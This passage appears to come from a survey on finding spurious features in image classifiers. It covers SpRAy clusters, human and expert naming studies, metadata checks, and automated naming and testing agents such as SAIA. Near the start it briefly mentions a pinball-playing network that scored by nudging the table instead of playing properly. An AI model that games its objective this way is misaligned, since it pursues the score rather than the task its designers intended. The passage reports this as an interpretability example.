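| Seeing what the images share | Easy | Easy if the colours differ clearly | Hard near the border between small and large |
| Judging whether it is legitimate | Easy | Requires knowing how laboratories prepare slides | Requires knowing that the stage depends on the cells |
| Thinking of rivals | Other text, contrast, image format | Type of tissue, stage of disease, scanner | Number of cell layers |

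Even someone who knows the subject may not be able to tell whether a feature is legitimate, because that can also depend on what the model is for. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe a neural network that learned to play a pinball video game without using the flippers. It moved the ball close to a high-scoring switch and then nudged the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over the switch indefinitely. This strategy makes sense if the goal is only a high score in that game, but it would be useless on a real pinball machine, which would end the turn after a few strong nudges.

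### What the method's developers say about expertise

Because reading attribution maps one by one depends so much on the examiner, Anders and colleagues offered SpRAy in their 2019 preprint as a more objective and automated alternative. That description fits the grouping step, which requires no knowledge of what a stethoscope is. A knowledgeable person must still examine the results, but clustering leaves them fewer things to examine.

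Delzer and Bender write that SpRAy can identify a model's strategies "with sufficient domain knowledge", and they assumed that they had enough to tell valid strategies from spurious ones.

The researchers doubted that other investigators could have found the same clusters without knowing about the planted feature, which is different from knowing the subject. A pathologist knows what a metastasis looks like but may not know that two hospitals' images differ in colour, because each hospital's pathologists mostly see their own slides. Domain knowledge helps an investigator interpret a cluster, but only if the relevant images form one. Everyone is familiar with faces, yet the researchers still could not find usable clusters for gender in the CelebA photographs.

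### Can an unreadable map still raise an alarm?

Lapuschkin and colleagues are more optimistic about lay readers. They distinguish three situations in which explanations are useful. If people know what a decision should depend on, they can judge whether it is sound. If they do not know but trust the model, they may learn something about the subject. For example, biologists can use explanations from a classifier that finds splice sites in gene sequences to see which parts of a sequence to study. Even people who cannot make sense of the explanations can use them to detect erratic behaviour.

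The only example for the last claim is the horse caption, which is a poor test because everyone can understand it. The padding around the aeroplanes is a better test. An investigator needs no knowledge of aircraft to notice that the relevance falls on rows of pixels that were not in the original photograph. They do need to know how the images were prepared, but the person who runs the classifier often knows this. The black bar across some Camelyon17 images would also look suspicious to anyone.

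These features all lie outside the subject or on top of it. Follicle size and tissue colour, by contrast, are properties of the subject itself, so the maps may be bright just where a lay reader expects. The reader would then have no reason to suspect a problem.

A lay reader may also raise false alarms. Suppose the maps of an eye-disease classifier form a cluster with relevance below the retina, where the reader did not expect any. The reader could take this as a discovery about the disease or as a fault in the model, depending on whether they trust the model. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe both situations, and the map is the same in each, so the reader needs domain knowledge or a further test to decide between them.

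The argument therefore holds in a weaker form. People who cannot interpret a cluster can still notice that it is unusual and pass it to someone who can interpret it. They will do this best for borders, marks and labels, and worst for features that belong to the tissue or object itself.

### Fifteen people name sixty groups of photographs

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how well people name groups of images found by slice discovery algorithms. These algorithms look for groups of similar images on which a model makes many mistakes. A person then describes the group in words, such as "stop signs in snow", as a hypothesis about where the model fails.

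Two algorithms formed the groups, and neither used attribution maps. Domino used image embeddings from CLIP, a separate network trained to match pictures with text. PlaneSpot used the activations in the last hidden layer of the model under study. Both also used the model's predictions. For comparison, the researchers formed other groups by picking misclassified images at random.

The model was a ResNet-18 that detected objects in everyday photographs. For each of five kinds of object (aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), the researchers took four groups from each of the three sources, giving 60 groups. The 15 participants were computer science students who knew some machine learning. Each named 12 groups, and three people named each group, giving 180 hypotheses.

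Participants saw 20 images from a group, with red borders around those where the model had missed the object. They wrote one description that fit as many of the images as possible and marked the images that matched it. They did not know which algorithm had produced the group.

To check a hypothesis, the researchers searched the dataset for images that fitted the description. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on comparison images of the same object. They found enough matching images for 136 of the 180 hypotheses, and 70 of those (51%) were correct.

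The result depended considerably on how the researchers searched for images. CLIP tends to return clear, typical pictures, which are easier for the classifier, so in the main check they compared the matching images with other pictures that CLIP had also selected. In a stricter version, they compared the matching images with all images of that object. In a more lenient one, they searched for images that fitted the hypothesis better than they fitted the object's name alone, which produced less typical and harder pictures.

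| Source of the groups | Correct, main check (%) | Correct, stricter check (%) | Correct, more lenient check (%) | Images marked as matching, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35 | 20 | 48 | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49 | 41 | 67 | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73 | 53 | 89 | 12.9 |
| All | 51 | 37 | 68 | |

The images in the row for random mistakes were picked at random from those in which the model failed to detect the object, yet people typically found a description that fitted nearly half of them. In the main check, about a third of these descriptions were correct. A plausible or even correct description is therefore weak evidence that the algorithm has found a meaningful group. Domino did clearly better than random selection in all three checks, but PlaneSpot's advantage could have been due to chance.

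### A good fit is not a correct name

A name that fits nearly every image in the group may still be wrong. Johnson and colleagues found almost no relationship between the number of matching images and whether a hypothesis was correct. For the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, the correlation was only 0.06. Of the hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses about these groups.

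A likely reason is that the algorithms favour images that the model gets wrong. Suppose a model detects 80% of all giraffes and also 80% of giraffes beside trees. Among 100 photographs of giraffes beside trees, it misses 20. If an algorithm returns only those 20, a participant will write "giraffes beside trees", which fits every image. But the hypothesis that the model does worse on giraffes beside trees is false, because it detects them at the same rate as other giraffes.

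Clusters of attribution maps can mislead in a similar way. If every image in a cluster has a ruler, the investigator also needs to look at images with rulers outside the cluster, because hundreds of them may have attribution maps that show no relevance on the ruler. Several participants in the study asked for something like this. One wanted to retrieve other images while writing a description, to test how good the description was.

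### How often people agreed

Three people each gave a hypothesis for each of the 40 groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. All three hypotheses meant the same thing for 10 groups, such as "broccoli on pizza". Only two agreed for 18 groups, and all three differed for 12. Overall, 48 of the 120 pairs of hypotheses agreed, or 40%.

Even this figure is generous, because the researchers counted a pair of descriptions as agreeing if either of two annotators thought they meant the same thing. The annotators disagreed about 22 of the 48 pairs counted as agreeing. Requiring both to approve would reduce agreement to 26 pairs, or 22%.

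The images showed familiar things, so the disagreement did not come from a lack of specialist knowledge. It may have come partly from the groups themselves. In an early trial that didn't ask for a single description, participants often combined two, such as giraffes in silhouette or giraffes with a striped animal. If a group contains two kinds of image, two people can give it different names that are each partly right.

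It is uncertain how far these results apply to SpRAy. A heatmap could help people agree by directing them to the same part of the image, but it could also draw attention away from a feature such as lighting. Naming what a model relies on also requires finding a cause, which is probably harder than describing where the model fails. "Broccoli on pizza", for example, describes where a model fails without identifying whether the cause is the cheese, the small pieces or the colours around them. To test this directly, researchers could show the same clusters to some people with heatmaps and to others without, and then check every name by editing images.

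### Retinal specialists name thirty clusters

Experts agreed much more closely in a study of age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. In *Deep-Learning-Based Clustering of OCT Images for Biomarker Discovery in Age-Related Macular Degeneration*, Holland, Kaye and colleagues (2024) looked for new visible signs of the disease in OCT scans, which show a cross-section of the retina. They trained a network on 46,496 scans from 3,456 patients without giving it any diagnoses.

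The researchers made two altered versions of each scan, for instance by cropping, rotating or brightening it, and trained the network to produce similar features for both, so that it learned to ignore these alterations. K-means then sorted scans into 30 clusters by these features, again not by attribution maps. The researchers did, however, make a GradCAM map for each scan to highlight what made it typical of its cluster.

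Two teams, each with a senior and a junior ophthalmologist, named the clusters independently in the following way:

1. The team looked at 10 randomly chosen scans from different patients, together with their maps.
2. It could also look at other clusters with the same disease grading.
3. It suggested up to three shared features, or called the cluster heterogeneous if no feature described most of the scans.
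4. It then saw 10 more scans and kept only the features that described most of those too.

The teams gave the same description for 27 of the 30 clusters. Of these, 23 showed signs related to the disease, and 4 reflected the quality of the image or scan. For the other 3, the teams disagreed or found no clear shared feature.

This is far higher than the 40% agreement between pairs of students, but expertise is only one possible reason. The specialists worked in pairs, could compare clusters, and checked their descriptions on new scans. Their clusters may also have been easier to name, because training had largely removed features such as brightness and rotation. A classifier trained in the ordinary way could rely on such features, and its clusters might be less tidy.

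Some of the distinctions would nevertheless be very hard for a lay reader. Several clusters differed mainly in the thickness of the choroid, a layer of blood vessels behind the retina. The specialists were most interested in a cluster with advanced tissue loss and a thick choroid, because they knew that tissue loss usually goes with a thin one. A lay reader who saw relevance on the choroid might have reported it as a fault because the choroid lies outside the retina.

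In one of the clusters that reflected scan quality, the scans were not centred on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. A reader who doesn't know what a centred scan looks like could easily make the reverse mistake and take the poor centring for a sign of disease.

The study shows that experts can describe groups of medical images consistently, but it does not show that their descriptions identify what a diagnostic model relies on. The network did not make diagnoses, and Holland and colleagues did not edit scans to test the names. They present the clusters as proposals that clinicians need to refine.

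### Checking clusters against metadata

Investigators who lack domain knowledge can partly make up for it by using information recorded with the images. Medical files often include the hospital, scanner, date and patient number. The investigator counts how often each value occurs in a cluster and compares this with the rest of the class.

Suppose 500 images of healthy tissue come in equal numbers from two hospitals, and 36 of the 40 images in one cluster come from hospital A. If the cluster had nothing to do with the hospital, we would expect about 20, and the chance of getting 36 or more would be less than one in ten million. An investigator who knows nothing about the tissue would still have good reason to suspect a difference between the hospitals.

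This calculation treats the images as independent, which they may not be. If the 36 images came from three patients, the cluster might reflect only those patients' tissue. Holland and colleagues therefore counted patients as well as images. Every cluster contained scans from at least 46 patients, although in one cluster of scarred retinas, 55 patients accounted for 235 scans.

A link between a cluster and a hospital does not identify the feature the classifier relies on. The hospital may stain its slides differently, use another scanner or treat older patients. If it has two scanners and the cluster contains images from only one of them, the scanner becomes a better explanation than the staining or the patients' age. But metadata includes only what somebody recorded, and a technician's habit of placing a ruler beside large lesions will probably not be in the file.

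Medical measurements can also help show whether a distinction matters. Holland and colleagues found separate clusters for fluid within the retina and fluid beneath it, which existing grading systems often combine. Patients in the first cluster read an average of 58.7 letters on an eye chart, compared with 68.2 in the second. Someone who couldn't see the difference in the scans could still tell from these numbers that it might be medically important. But the gap in eyesight doesn't prove that the distinction is a legitimate basis for a diagnosis, because a hospital might use a different scanner for patients with poor sight.

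Comparing clusters with the existing labels can expose labeling errors. One cluster contained scans that graders had marked as healthy, but the specialists saw abnormalities where the retina meets the gel that fills the eye. An investigator who trusted the labels might have concluded that the network was wrong.

### Comparing a cluster with its neighbour

People who look at one cluster on its own tend to describe what is typical of the whole class, so the investigator should ask what distinguishes it from the nearest other cluster. For example, if 18 of 20 giraffe photographs in one cluster show grass, and 17 of 20 in the nearest other cluster do too, "grass" looks like a poor name for the first cluster.

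The retinal clusters show why it helps to compare clusters with each other. Two of them contained healthy retinas but differed in choroid thickness. Someone who looked at either cluster alone would probably have called it "healthy". Johnson and colleagues also suggest letting users compare the images in a group with images outside it.

An investigator can check whether a proposed difference between two clusters is real by asking another person to sort 20 new images using only a written description of it. Each image is drawn at random from one of the clusters. Someone who guesses will get about 10 right and has about a 0.6% chance of getting at least 16 right. If the person does well, the description captures something that separates the clusters, but this may only be correlated with the feature the model uses. For example, a person could sort follicles quite well by size even if the model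 had grouped them by their layers of cells.

### Independent names and written predictions

Several people should name each cluster separately before they discuss it. Once one person has said "pink tissue", the others will find it hard to see the images differently. If their names differ, each name is a rival explanation that the investigator can test, which is why Johnson and colleagues think disagreement can be useful. If the names agree, the feature is at least easy to see, but people with the same gap in their knowledge can agree and still be wrong. Five lay readers might all write "pink tissue" without knowing whether the colour was a sign of disease.

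It is better if the people naming a cluster know different things. For tissue slides, they might be a pathologist, a technician who prepares slides and an engineer who knows how the images reached the classifier. The pathologist can best judge signs of cancer, while the technician may be the only one who recognises a difference in staining.

Each person should also write down what would count as an example of the feature. Johnson and colleagues had to do this to check the participants' descriptions. For "people feeding a giraffe", they required at least one person in the picture and food either in the person's hand or in the giraffe's mouth. They applied such rules without knowing the model's error rate on the images or which algorithm had produced the group. A description such as "large follicle" also needs a rule, such as a minimum diameter.

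The last step before testing is to write down the expected result. The participants had to estimate the model's accuracy on images that matched their description and say how confident they were. For a cluster of attribution maps, the prediction would be about the effect of an edit, such as "giving these slides the colours of hospital B will lower the cancer score by at least 0.3". A lay reader can write and test such a prediction as well as an expert can. Writing it down first prevents them from deciding afterwards that they had expected whatever change occurred. Johnson and colleagues also propose showing people examples that contradict their hypothesis, since many tools mainly retrieve examples similar to the supporting ones.

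If the prediction comes true, the investigator has evidence that the model relies on colour, but may still not know whether it should. A specialist can settle this by comparing the slide before and after the edit and saying whether the diagnosis has changed, without naming any clusters or knowing how the classifier works. Even a full review need not take long, since the retinal specialists named 30 clusters in 90-minute interviews, or about three minutes per cluster. An investigator who can find a specialist should ask early, and use the substitutes to decide which clusters to show them.

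## Automatic naming and testing of candidate features

At three minutes per cluster, a person would take 150 hours to name three clusters in each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Researchers have therefore begun to use multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text and answer in words. Some of the resulting programs only suggest names, while others also make new images to test those names.

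### From highlighted images to a name

Kůr, Bajger and colleagues (2025), in *LLEXICORP*, automated the naming of channels in VGG-16. They start from CRP, which picks the channels most relevant to a prediction and finds reference images for each channel. Every reference image comes with a heatmap of where the channel is active. GPT-4o, a multimodal language model, then works in three steps:

1. It looks at a channel's reference images and heatmaps and describes the visual pattern they share.
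2. It looks at the original photograph and the channel's heatmap, and explains how the pattern relates to the predicted class.
3. It combines the explanations for all the channels into a short summary, without seeing the images again.

In one example, VGG-16 labelled a photograph of a lizard "American chameleon". A channel that GPT-4o named "lizards" accounted for 41% of the relevance in the top five channels, and one it named "elongated green leaves or stems" accounted for 21%. The second name suggests the hypothesis that VGG-16 recognises the lizard partly by the foliage.

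The first step would also work for a SpRAy cluster if the investigator gave the model some of the cluster's images with their heatmaps. It helps to let the model decline to answer, since people find descriptions even for randomly chosen images. The naming prompt in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) lets the model answer that there is no visual concept.

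The second step is riskier because GPT-4o already has the predicted class. For a photograph labelled "cheeseburger", one channel's reference images showed wooden sticks side by side, but its heatmap highlighted French fries. GPT-4o explained that fries look like sticks and often come with cheeseburgers. This is plausible, but a fluent model could produce a similar explanation for most objects found near a cheeseburger. Kůr and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to rate explanations for eight images. Such ratings can show whether the text is helpful, but not whether VGG-16 would still predict "cheeseburger" without the fries.

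### Scoring a name on new images

A good name should let us predict how the model responds to images that weren't used to choose the name. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the usual procedure for text. One language model describes what an internal feature responds to, and another uses only this description to predict the feature's activation on new texts. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adapts this procedure to images by cutting them into patches and captioning each patch.

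For a classifier, a program can generate 10 images that should score high if the feature's name is right and 10 that should score low. The predictiveness score is the share of all 20 images that fall on the expected side of a threshold. If 8 of the first 10 and 9 of the second 10 do, the score is 17/20 = 0.85, compared with about 0.5 for guessing.

A wrong name can still get a high score. For example, if a classifier responds to grass but the proposed name is "horses in a meadow", the name can score well because nearly every generated meadow will contain grass. Images of horses in a snow-covered meadow would help show whether the classifier responds to the grass or to the named scene.

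### Where the candidates come from

LLEXICORP starts from attributions, so it focuses on channels that contributed to the output. *From What to How* (2025) also uses attributions, but for components inside CLIP. It flags important components that do not fit the expected meaning of the class, such as one for red backgrounds in melanoma detection.

Other systems start from activations. Kroeger and Bindschaedler extended their cluster paths to a vision transformer by asking a language model what distinguishes images whose paths differ only slightly. *AnyBottle* (2026) gives an agent 25 rounds to generate and edit images before it must name a visual concept. As with clusters of activations, a feature named this way may not affect the network's answer.

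A third set of systems starts from errors. *VISLIX* (2025) uses language models to explain individual false alarms and missed objects, then to summarise the explanations for each group. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) looks for words that are more common in the clinical reports of misclassified images than in those of correctly classified images of the same class. These systems can overlook Clever Hans behaviour because it mostly produces correct answers.

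Other methods propose candidate features without looking inside the classifier. *UNBOX* (2026) searches for words and generated images that produce a high score, and needs neither the training data nor the network's activations. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) prompts a language model to list concepts for a class, such as "pointy ears" for cats, then uses the classifier's own features to select among them. The list is easy to read, but it is unlikely to include cues unrelated to the class, such as a caption in the corner of the image.

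### An agent that checks its own conclusions

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li et al.) describes SAIA, an agent that proposes features and tests them. The agent is a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that writes and runs code and chooses its next step based on the results. It can retrieve the real images that score highest for a class, generate and edit images, and measure the classifier's score for each image.

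SAIA runs experiments until it produces a description of a candidate feature. A separate language model then writes prompts for 10 pictures of the object with the feature and 10 without it. If the classifier's average scores for the two sets are too close, SAIA analyzes the pictures that did not fit and starts another round. For example, it first concluded that a classifier scored teddy bears higher in educational settings, then found that the highest scores came from pictures of children playing with them. SAIA usually stops after two to four rounds. Ten rounds, the maximum, cost about $3.

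To measure how often SAIA finds the right feature, the researchers built 130 models with known dependencies of 18 types. Each model combines an object detector *O* with a detector for an attribute, such as a beach background. For an image *x* that contains the object, the score is

$$C(x) = \begin{cases} O(x) & \text{if the attribute is present}\\ (1-\alpha)\,O(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

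The paper describes α inconsistently, but this formula matches its statement that a larger α means stronger reliance. At α = 0.9, a bird away from the beach gets a tenth of its usual score.

The predictiveness of SAIA's descriptions rose over the rounds and exceeded that of three simpler methods. The first named the feature from the highest-scoring images alone. The second was MAIA, an earlier agent that does not check its conclusions, and the third took the best of ten such agents. The researchers also asked GPT-4 which description was closer to the true dependency. At α = 0.9, it chose SAIA's description over each rival's 59% to 62% of the time, modestly above the 50% expected by chance.

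Ten other models each depended on two attributes, such as wood and a beach for a bench. The table shows how many of these attributes the agents found.

| Model's rule | Agent | Found neither | Found one | Found both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attributes needed | SAIA | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Both attributes needed | MAIA | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Either attribute enough | SAIA | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Either attribute enough | MAIA | 3 | 2 | 0 |

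Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA does poorly on the "either" rule because it stops after finding one attribute. But SAIA found neither attribute in three of its four failures, so this can explain only one of them. Another likely reason is that removing one attribute does not lower the score while the other is present. For the bench, SAIA's final answer was "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings", perhaps because such benches are often wooden.

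The image generator can also hide a dependency. When prompted for "a person wearing a tie", it almost always drew a man. If the classifier responds more strongly to ties on men, there are then few pictures of women in ties to compare against. When the researchers varied the strength of the generator's bias, SAIA always found the dependency, but it needed more rounds when the generator mostly drew men.

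SAIA also proposed that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. In generated pictures, the average score was 0.54 with a crosswalk and 0.33 without one. The gap was larger in real photographs, where the scores were 0.49 and 0.07. For CLIP's apparent reliance on classrooms to recognise teachers, the gap shrank from 0.05 in generated pictures to 0.02 in real ones. The real photographs were not edited, so pedestrians on crosswalks may also have been larger or easier to see.

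*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) presents Detect, another program that tests features by generating images. Detect showed that two models with similar accuracy relied on different irrelevant features. SpRAy did not reliably identify these features, especially when they occurred together with features that belonged to the class. But Detect needs a good image generator for the subject, and errors in dividing the image into parts can cause it to label a relevant feature as spurious.

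### Testing thousands of words

In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested about 20,000 common English words and some specialist terms, instead of asking a language model for a few suggestions. They mainly studied multimodal models that judge whether skin lesions are malignant.

A CLIP model first rates how well each word fits each image. For every word *k*, the method then finds the direction $v_k$ in the studied model's activations that best predicts these ratings. The word's importance is the average effect of a small step in that direction on the output score *S*:

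$$\psi_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\langle \nabla_{a_i} S,\ v_k\right\rangle$$

Here $a_i$ is the list of activations for image *i*, and *N* is the number of images. The researchers apply the Bonferroni correction, so with 20,000 words, *p* has to be below 0.0000025.

A test of the method used models trained with simple shapes. During training, a spurious feature usually appeared with one label, but in the images used for the analysis it usually appeared with the other. The method correctly identified the direction of the feature's effect in 92% of 60 trials, compared with 18% for a simpler method that used only correlations between words and outputs. An investigator may face the same reversal when testing a model on images from a different hospital.

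The method failed for features of position, such as whether a shape was on the left or right. Janizek and colleagues note that attribution maps do best on these features. A map can show that the lower left corner matters, and a word list can help identify what about the corner matters.

### Naming coloured patches in skin images

Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, start from raw images, without class names or labels. A multimodal model, Qwen3-VL, writes 16 descriptions of each image. CLIP then scores how well a description *c* fits its own image *x* compared with all the images *x′* in a batch:

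$$R(c,x) = \log\frac{\exp(s(c,x)/0.07)}{\sum_{x'}\exp(s(c,x')/0.07)}$$

where *s* is the similarity between a description and an image. Suppose there are three images. If "orange circular marker" has a similarity of 0.30 to its own image and 0.16 to the other two, its score is −0.24. If "skin lesion" has a similarity of 0.30 to all three, its score is −1.10. The researchers train Qwen3-VL to prefer descriptions with higher scores, so it learns to mention what distinguishes an image from others.

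The model was trained on nature photographs, then applied unchanged to 29,967 images of skin lesions. Like ISIC 2019, this collection has coloured patches beside some of the benign lesions. The model produced descriptions such as "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch", although it had been given no description of the patches.

The researchers used these descriptions to remove 6,463 training images. Of these, 95.5% contained a patch, and those made up 83.4% of all training images with one. They then retrained a simple classifier on the remaining images and pasted patches onto malignant lesions that it had classified correctly. The patches still led it to classify 59.9% of these lesions as benign, down from 74.9% for the classifier trained on all the images.

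The model wrote the descriptions without labels, but the researchers used labels to decide which descriptions mattered. They ranked groups of descriptions by how well each group identified images from a source known to contain patches, and kept the top ten. Without this information, someone would have had to pick out the patches from everything else the model described. The descriptions concern only the images, so the evidence that the classifier relied on patches came from the pasting test.

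Ten volunteers preferred the trained model's descriptions to the untrained model's 96% of the time. But Xiang and colleagues had told the volunteers to treat any details about the background as low quality, and someone looking for spurious features would often want those details.

### Finding spurious features in concept circuits

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, look for spurious features inside vision transformers. They train an additional network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate part of the transformer's computation with only a few active concepts at a time. The link from concept *s* to a later concept *t* has the strength

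$$w_{s\to t} = \left\langle \sum_l d_s^{\,l},\ e_t\right\rangle$$

where $d_s^{\,l}$ is what *s* contributes at layer *l*, and $e_t$ is the pattern that activates *t*. The resulting graph of concepts and links is a concept circuit.

For a given class, the researchers take a concept that strongly influences the class score and look for other concepts that are strongly linked to it but rarely active in the same images. They count how often the concepts occur together in images of the class from three datasets combined, so that the result depends less on the peculiarities of any one dataset. The method identified graffiti as a spurious feature for freight cars and bird feeders as one for hummingbirds. Both results agree with earlier findings, but two examples are too few to estimate how often the method is right.

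Chen and colleagues believe their work is the first that aims to find spurious correlations without domain knowledge. Their rule replaces a judgement about the subject with a count, but the count can mislead. Water usually surrounds boats and growing follicles are usually large, so the rule could class water and large size as legitimate features. It could also flag a rare but genuine sign of a disease as spurious. The researchers list as a limitation that a person still has to look at images to find out that a concept stands for graffiti.

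There is better evidence that the links matter to the model. The researchers weighted each link by how often its two concepts were active together and switched off the ten most important concepts for each of 50 ImageNet classes. A CLIP model's average accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, while switching off random concepts did not lower it.

They also switched off background concepts in a model that distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds. Accuracy on waterbirds photographed on land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. However, they chose the concepts by comparing training images that had water backgrounds with those that had land backgrounds, so they had to know that the background was the problem and which background each image had.

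### Screening on real data before editing

Generating and checking edited images takes time, so it makes sense to discard weak candidates first. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) does this for text classifiers. A language model proposes patterns, each written as a short piece of code that checks whether a text contains it. *UNMASK* keeps the patterns associated with a label in the data, then looks at real examples that contain the pattern but have a different label. If the classifier predicts the associated label unusually often for these examples, another language model edits the pattern out of some texts in the last stage.

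For the horse caption, the screening step would use captioned photographs without horses. If the classifier labelled these as horses no more often than it did uncaptioned ones, the investigator could move on to another candidate. But this step can discard a feature that matters only when the real object is also present, such as the mannequin head in the pictures of stoles.

### How much domain knowledge is still necessary?

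Language models have processed far more text about most subjects than a lay reader has. Given a cluster of ovarian follicles, a model might generate the hypothesis that the classifier relies on the layers of granulosa cells rather than on size. It is less likely to identify a scanner change at a particular hospital, because few people write about such changes.

Prior knowledge can also mislead an agent. SAIA performed worse on models with unexpected preferences, such as aprons worn by men, than on models that matched common stereotypes. Li and colleagues suspect that the language model's existing biases limit the hypotheses it considers and make it favour evidence for them.

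Naming models may also describe what people tend to notice instead of what the classifier uses. For a picture of a jumping horse, "horse jumping a fence" is a more natural description than "slightly yellow photograph". *CB-SLICE* (2026) objects that outside naming models have no connection to the classifier's internal logic. These models can also have their own faults. *From What to How* acknowledges that spurious correlations may affect the CLIP model it uses to compare meanings.

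Some features have no convenient name. According to *CFM* (2026), choosing the closest term from a fixed vocabulary works well for general concepts but fails for fine-grained ones. SAIA's benchmark does not test this problem, because its dependencies have simple descriptions such as "red bus". Specialist word lists and clinical reports can help, but the domain knowledge then comes from the people who wrote them.

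Defenders of automatic naming can reply that an intervention test can reject a wrong name regardless of who proposed it. For example, the checks on DiDAE's edited pictures showed that "hertfordshire" was a poor candidate for the fireboat classifier. If testing takes little effort, it is acceptable for a program to make many bad suggestions. This reply is strong for everyday photographs, where anyone can see whether an edit has worked, but weaker for tissue slides, where judging the edit may still take a specialist.

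Testing candidate features cannot identify one that nobody has proposed. If an agent tests colour, texture and background while the classifier relies on follicle size, it may correctly reject all three without finding the feature that matters. Covering the whole bright region can show that the list of candidates is incomplete. Suppose this lowers the score by 0.7, while editing all the named features together lowers it by only 0.1. If control edits rule out damage from the covering itself, the classifier probably relies on something else in that region, and a specialist may be able to identify it from the images.
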